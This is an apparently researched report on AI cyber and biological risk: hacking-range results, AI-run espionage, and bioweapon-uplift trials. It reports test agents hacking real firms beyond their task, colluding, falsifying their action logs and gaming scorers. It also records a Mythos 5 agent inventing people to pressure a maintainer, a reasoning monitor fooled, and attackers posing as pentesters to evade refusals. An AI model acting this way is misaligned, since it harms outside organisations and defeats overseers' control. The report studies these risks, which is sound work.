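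Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a real network the attempts might not be independent, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

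Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. The similar results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they do little to show that it was less dangerous.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate office, management and research networks. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five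 hours*.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research network, and they received no instructions on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

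| Range | Model | Completed attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none |
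| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

### What made the test easier

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but has to keep getting help from the model for hours while OpenAI monitors the account. Still, by late 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although DSIT notes that the time needed to find a general method had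 risen from minutes to several hours.

Those safeguards also matter less once attackers can run a similar open-weight model themselves, because they can remove its safeguards and no company can close their accounts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they are four to six months behind the best models.

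The second condition was that no person or AI responded to alarms, although automated protection ran on the simulated computers. A real security team might notice something unusual during a 15-hour attack and disconnect the affected machines. Irregular's results suggest that active defenders would make a difference, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of its network attack tasks but only 52% of its evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The models' ability to hide seems to have improved much less than their ability to break in.

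A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they could reach the network's internal systems without first breaking into its outward-facing computers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

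The error matters because gaining access is a separate problem. According to the NCSC figures in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting applications open to the public, sending phishing messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. We can infer little from the Zero Energy runs about how well a model would do any of these.

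Other simplifications were smaller. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also kept the internet off. This was a sensible precaution, since agents in 10 of 122 runs of an earlier test had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

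### Would it work on a real company?

Zero Energy differs from a real network in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security. It also has no staff who might click on a malicious link and no forgotten, outdated servers. A typical company might therefore be easier to enter than Zero Energy, but harder to move through unnoticed if it has a good security team.

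Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He does not think the result proves that AI can reliably break into well-protected organisations or evade a capable security team. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours rather than days.

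OpenAI gives its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's researchers said their findings support a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Irregular, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy had strong technical protection but no active defenders, so it fits the second criterion only if a target can count as hardened without them.

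AISI did not measure how much the models help human attackers. Skilled criminals can already break into company networks, so the models may change the number of attacks more than what an attack can achieve. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800. If defenders stopped 95 of them, the attacker would have spent $3,360 for each of the other five, much less than a ransom could bring in. This estimate depends most on the share of attempts that defenders would stop, which tests on a range without defenders cannot measure.

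## What have attackers and AI agents done on real networks?

Spies and criminals have used AI to break into real companies and governments. In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents had also broken into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The two problems need different remedies, because a criminal who uses an AI model to rob an airline is misusing it, whereas an agent that hacks a company while trying to pass a test is malfunctioning. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish on its own, but the incidents reported in July have made that statement out of date.

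### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and confirms only a handful of successful intrusions.

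A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what it had found. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the attackers got around this by posing as security firm employees testing a client's defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, which makes an attack harder to catch with any safeguard that judges one request at a time. The attackers were eventually detected because their activity was so persistent.

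The 80 to 90% figure measures labour. If human labour limits such a group, handing 80% of it to Claude would let the same people run five times as many operations, and handing over 90% would let them run ten times as many. Claude's work was not reliable enough for gains that large. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own records, which cannot include any work the group did without Claude.

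### Which tasks do attackers give to AI?

Most attackers have used AI in a more limited way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Task | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building tools, mostly malware | 69% |
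| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude for programming help while preparing. Only 54 used it to move through a victim's network, as the Chinese group had. Those 54 had the highest average risk score, although the scoring system is Anthropic's own and the scores partly reflect how much the model contributed. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify.

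Later cases look more like the Chinese campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions.

One group, which public reports link to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Most of the targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any that had been detected.

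Criminals made similar use of AI. Anthropic suspects that several of the people it banned were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They breached one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole victims' keys to AI services, which they could keep using even if their own accounts were closed. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

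Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to ordinary cybercrime. Europol's April 2026 warning, for example, was about a simpler use of AI, to tailor and automate scams. But the attackers in all the hacking cases used models weaker than Anthropic's most capable ones.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that AI agents had driven "end to end". The company did not know who was behind them and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own.

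OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some safeguards turned off. It had given the agents exercises to solve in a closed environment. The agents went to Hugging Face looking for material that would help them pass, though OpenAI had not asked them to attack it.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. They obtained passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a connected group of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

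Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI took longer to realise it was involved. On 19 July it received an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared what they had found.

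OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day.

After the discovery, OpenAI blocked the test from running, cut its research environment's outside connections and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely and to respond to incidents in a more centralised way.

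### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three real organisations. Each test was a capture-the-flag puzzle set in a fictional company's systems. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

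Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of customer or other business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

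The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the faulty setup, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the original run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in its original run, but this may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

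Anthropic named two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. In an artificial recreation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is an improvement, though the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

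The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found comparable behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI traced the behaviour back to 25 July, three days before an alert revealed it. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour and found no resulting harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", an apt term for a system that fulfils a request in a way the requester never wanted.

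Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules under which the tests resumed. Testers must keep the internet off by default, check that each exercise has a solution and watch runs as they happen. They must also tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make a claim of no access false.

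### Is this loss of control?

All of these agents acted against their operators' intentions. Loss of control also requires that the operators could not readily stop them, and that is less clear. Staff at OpenAI and AISI shut the tests down once they realised what was happening. But operators cannot stop an attack they have not noticed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its agents until 20 July. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months.

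These incidents were therefore temporary losses of control, not merely configuration accidents, and better monitoring could have shortened them.

The larger fear is that an AI system will pursue its own goals, deceive people, copy itself and resist shutdown. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents came somewhat closer to the feared behaviour, because they cooperated on a large scale and some falsified parts of the records of their actions. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

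People who worry about loss of control can reply that a system with ordinary goals can still be dangerous. Passwords, extra computers and administrator rights are useful for almost any task, so a system that pursues even a dull task relentlessly may try to acquire them. The July incidents are strong evidence for this argument, and an experiment by Anthropic adds to it. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

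However, the circumstances were unusual. The companies had asked the models to hack something, switched off safeguards and set some exercises that were impossible to solve. An agent that books train tickets has much less reason to break into anything. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies have an interest in these conclusions, and Anthropic itself found that a monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

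Similar conduct during everyday work, or sustained efforts to hide from human overseers, would be much stronger evidence for the larger fear. Both companies' answers to the European Commission's questions may show whether either has happened.

### Did AI cause the rise in attacks?

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of banned accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

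Better detection can increase the number of recorded attacks even if the actual number stays the same. Suppose criminals carry out 4,000 attacks every year. If investigators find 25% of them one year and 40% the next, the recorded total rises by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. New reporting duties can have the same effect.

Attacks can also become more common for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a war, a new supply of stolen passwords or a serious flaw in popular software. Attackers who use AI might have attacked without it. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters, for example, were breaking into organisations before AI agents could do much of the work. The share of attacks involving AI could therefore rise, even to 100%, without any increase in the number of attacks.

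People can also fail to recognise an attack by AI agents. Hugging Face recognised that AI agents were attacking it, but two of Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had attacked them. An investigator who finds malware usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. An AI company may be able to tell, but only if the attacker used that company's service.

A better test would compare the number of victims per operator and the length of each intrusion in similar groups before and after they adopted AI. The three-hour takeover suggests that AI may have helped the criminals work faster, but measuring how much would require knowing how long they typically take without it.

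### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers need only one way into a network, while defenders have to protect every computer on it. Attackers also often lose very little when an attempt fails, and AI lets them make more attempts. Anthropic also argues that AI has shifted the burden onto defenders. Security companies used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the attackers to write more. The Russian group's agents could rewrite it automatically.

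Defenders have advantages too. A software company can examine its own code before anyone else sees it and remove flaws that attackers could otherwise use. Hugging Face relied largely on its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that defenders should have access to powerful models. Both companies sell those models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

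The outcome of a software flaw depends mostly on how quickly defenders install the patch that fixes it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before defenders update.

Suppose a company takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers need 10 days to develop an attack from it. The company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company changes nothing, it is exposed for 13 days. If the company also cuts its own time to 2 days, it is exposed for 1 day, less than before either side had AI.

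AI can help defenders write patches, but many delays come after a patch is written. A hospital has to check that an update will not break a scanner, and may have to wait to install it until no patient needs the machine. Some old machines no longer receive updates. Automatic repairs also need further checking, since many of those that Zhang and colleagues tested passed automatic checks but were wrong. As AI improves, a large cloud company that can update thousands of servers overnight may therefore become safer while a small hospital becomes more exposed.

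Patching speed matters less when the software's maker does not yet know about a flaw. Defenders then have to find the flaw before attackers do, or notice the intrusion early enough to contain it. Patches also do not protect against weak or stolen passwords, which Anthropic's models and the ShinyHunters affiliates both exploited. Defenders have to replace those passwords quickly. Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it about them.

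## Can a chatbot help someone make a biological weapon?

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing comparable to the hacked servers and stolen files that cyberattacks leave behind. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. The evidence comes mostly from exams and trials. Chatbots clearly help people with no training in biology answer hard questions about it. The largest laboratory trial did not show that they help such people finish the practical work, but it used models from 2025 and was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

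### Why biological attacks are rare

US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still a series of contaminated letters that killed five people in 2001. The simplest explanation, which catastrophic risk researcher David Manheim gave Transformer, is that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the training and resources to make a biological weapon.

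In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had made a small amount of the poison ricin in his flat. Foreign intelligence services had noticed his online purchases and warned the German authorities. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison for planning an Islamist attack. He made the ricin without a chatbot, but ricin does not spread from person to person, so his plot was much less ambitious than releasing a contagious virus, which is what biosecurity experts fear most.

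Someone planning an attack has to overcome several separate barriers. They need to know what to do and in what order. They also need hands-on skill, which comes from practice and is hard to put into writing. An experienced scientist can see that cells are unhealthy, for instance, but may struggle to explain how they can tell. The attacker must also get materials, equipment and a place to work without attracting attention. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that laboratory machines break down and that someone working in secret cannot safely call a repair service. The attacker must also intend to kill, and keep that intent through months of failed experiments. The man in Cologne had the intent and enough knowledge, but buying his materials gave him away.

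Chatbots mostly make the necessary knowledge easier to get. They may help a little with skill, for example by interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment, but they do not supply a laboratory or a motive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that they could still make attacks more likely. If few people have both the skill and the intent to kill, a tool that gives everyone the skill could be dangerous without changing anybody's intentions. Thousands of biologists never harm anyone, but this shows only that skilled people seldom have the intent.

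An attacker also has to release a weapon effectively after making it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had not worked out how to do this when it released a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people but could have killed far more. Most tests of AI cover only the laboratory stage, so they could miss help that a chatbot gives with other stages of an attack.

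### Exams in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them, and excludes openly hazardous material. In the usual format, each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing would be right about one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

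Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on virology questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). By spring 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind. The AI company Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, including its own, Beam, for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a SecureBio test about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the typical expert.

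Such results suggest that chatbots do more than repeat what a search engine would find, since the experts could use search engines too. But the tests measure how well a model answers questions written by specialists. A novice would have to work out what to ask and then act on the answer.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps novices with biology tasks. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight biology tests. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it.

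AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. That is about 12 more correct answers per 100 questions, though novices with AI still got more than 80 wrong. The headline result was that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds divide the chance of being right by the chance of being wrong, so they rise faster than accuracy does.

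On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, which put them ahead of the experts. They also beat experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novice scores come from the ten people who did the written tests, too few to represent the full range of novices.

The models usually scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Some novices presumably rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

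AI did not help participants on one long virology task. They scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed AI's main advantage, finding the right source. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

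### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

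Three core tasks in the trial represented the work of building a virus from scratch, although the virus used was harmless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Core task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

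The last row represents four people with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was so imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

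The researchers also combined all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core work, in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85% probability that AI helped at least a little. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less confidence than the main result, but it makes a very large effect on a single task unlikely.

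People with AI also made more progress before they got stuck. They were ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and finished growing their cells about six days sooner on average. An attacker with a year to work might turn such progress into success, or might get stuck sooner at the same difficult step as the participants.

The trial differed from a real plot in ways that could make AI's help seem either more or less important. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. The companies' models also ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. On the other hand, participants could not work on the problem at home or ask a more experienced friend.

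### Why did the trials disagree?

The simplest explanation is that the computer-based trial measured knowledge, while the laboratory trial also required skill. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it lightly. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

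But a lack of skill was only part of the problem. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The paper concentrates on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials and a method. A person could do this entirely at a computer, so a chatbot ought to be useful for it.

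Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original trial counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and their notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

That changes the estimate of how hard the practical work was. If 56 people had started correctly, the 12 successes would mean that 21% of them managed the practical work. Since 29 did, the figure is 41%. If all 60 had received and followed good advice, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice could have made a considerable difference.

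The models had often given wrong advice, and the novices could not tell. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, says in the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help are badly placed to notice its mistakes. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely certain of an answer. In a laboratory, a mistake like that can waste all the work that follows.

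The new analysis shows that some of the failures in the laboratory trial came from errors that better models can avoid. This weakens the argument, which sceptics have based on the trial, that the need for practical skill will protect us however good chatbots become. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors and cope better with badly worded questions.

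### The arithmetic of a long chain

Making a biological weapon, like carrying out a cyberattack, takes many steps that all have to work. In Olvera's example, a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole project has a 0.8% chance. The table shows how that overall chance changes if AI improves the chances at some or all of the steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all seven |
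|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% |
| 80% at two steps, 50% at the other five | 2% |
| 70% at every step | 8% |
| 90% at every step | 48% |

A sceptic can point out that large improvements at two steps still leave a 98% chance of failure. A single very difficult step also limits the whole project. If an attacker has only a 5% chance of obtaining the materials unnoticed, perfect advice on every other step cannot raise the overall chance of success above 5%.

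Someone more worried can point to the third row, where a moderate improvement at every step makes success ten times as likely. If 100 groups tried, the expected number of successes would rise from fewer than one to about eight, and a single success with a contagious virus could be catastrophic. The two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about which steps AI improves and how many people will try.

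The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. But a group that is good at one laboratory task is probably good at others. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but almost half of the skilled groups complete every step. About 24% of all groups therefore succeed, roughly 30 times the simple estimate.

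Active Site's results show the same pattern. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% for people with AI and 1% for people without. The actual rates of completing all three were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. This was partly by design, since participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. The multiplied rates also imply a small advantage for the AI group, which did not appear among the nine people who finished.

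Attackers can also repeat a failed step. With three independent tries at a step that has a 50% chance of working, an attacker has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing seven such steps is 39%. But every extra month and purchase gives the police another opportunity to notice. Attackers may also not discover a mistake until several steps later, when they can no longer tell what went wrong. The 0.8% figure therefore shows how chains work, but it is not an estimate of anyone's real chances.

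### Newer models and more experienced users

Both trials used 2025 models, and there is much less evidence about people using newer models. Reflection ran a small trial before it released Beam in 2026. It asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours writing a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They did no laboratory work, and an expert marked the plans.

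Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial cannot support such a broad conclusion. It had no group with only the internet, so it could compare the two models but could not measure uplift. The average is also a poor summary of the danger when one person does far better than everyone else. That person may have been lucky or unusually good at using chatbots. A sample of 20 is too small to show how common such people are, which matters more to a security service than the typical score of zero.

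People with some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers. The Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, doctoral-level biologists using the company's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every plan still contained a critical error that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives.

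Those were written plans, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts, even though a little help might be enough for an expert to succeed. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers pilot such trials and repeat the novice ones about every six months. Active Site has planned a follow-up with newer models. Its first trial took about six months to publish, during which companies released four new leading models that were better at biology.

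Some of the most alarming accounts come from specialists whom AI companies hire to test their products. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described one chatbot's answers as chilling, partly because they included ideas he had not asked for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman's expertise qualifies him to recognise a dangerous idea, but it also makes him an unusual user, and a conversation without a comparison group cannot show how much the chatbot added.

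Even if AI made novices much more successful, the risk of an attack would not rise by the same amount. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double, presumably because they thought the difficulty of getting materials and a lack of intent would still prevent most attacks. These forecasts are only informed opinion, and the same respondents had overestimated AI's effect in the first trial, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

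### Safeguards since 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after concluding that they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. None of them claimed to have shown that a model could do this. Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because, in its own small trials, the model had helped novices plan how to acquire such weapons.

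Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers that may block the answer if the model fails to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues are pessimistic about these measures. They report that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote, so the figure would include people who never triggered a safeguard as well as those who got past one. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory problems that a model had no clear reason to refuse.

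By contrast, safeguards repeatedly interrupted the tests in the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examined whether AI agents can operate specialised biology software. The leading closed models often refused questions about risky work, or a filter blocked them. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not prove that safeguards have improved, but they suggest that safeguards respond mainly to requests that look dangerous and are much less effective against a series of innocent-looking questions.

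Stricter filters would stop more of those questions but would also obstruct scientists who work on vaccines and treatments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, since an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But a chatbot cannot reliably tell an attacker from a medical researcher, and misleading the researcher could also be dangerous.

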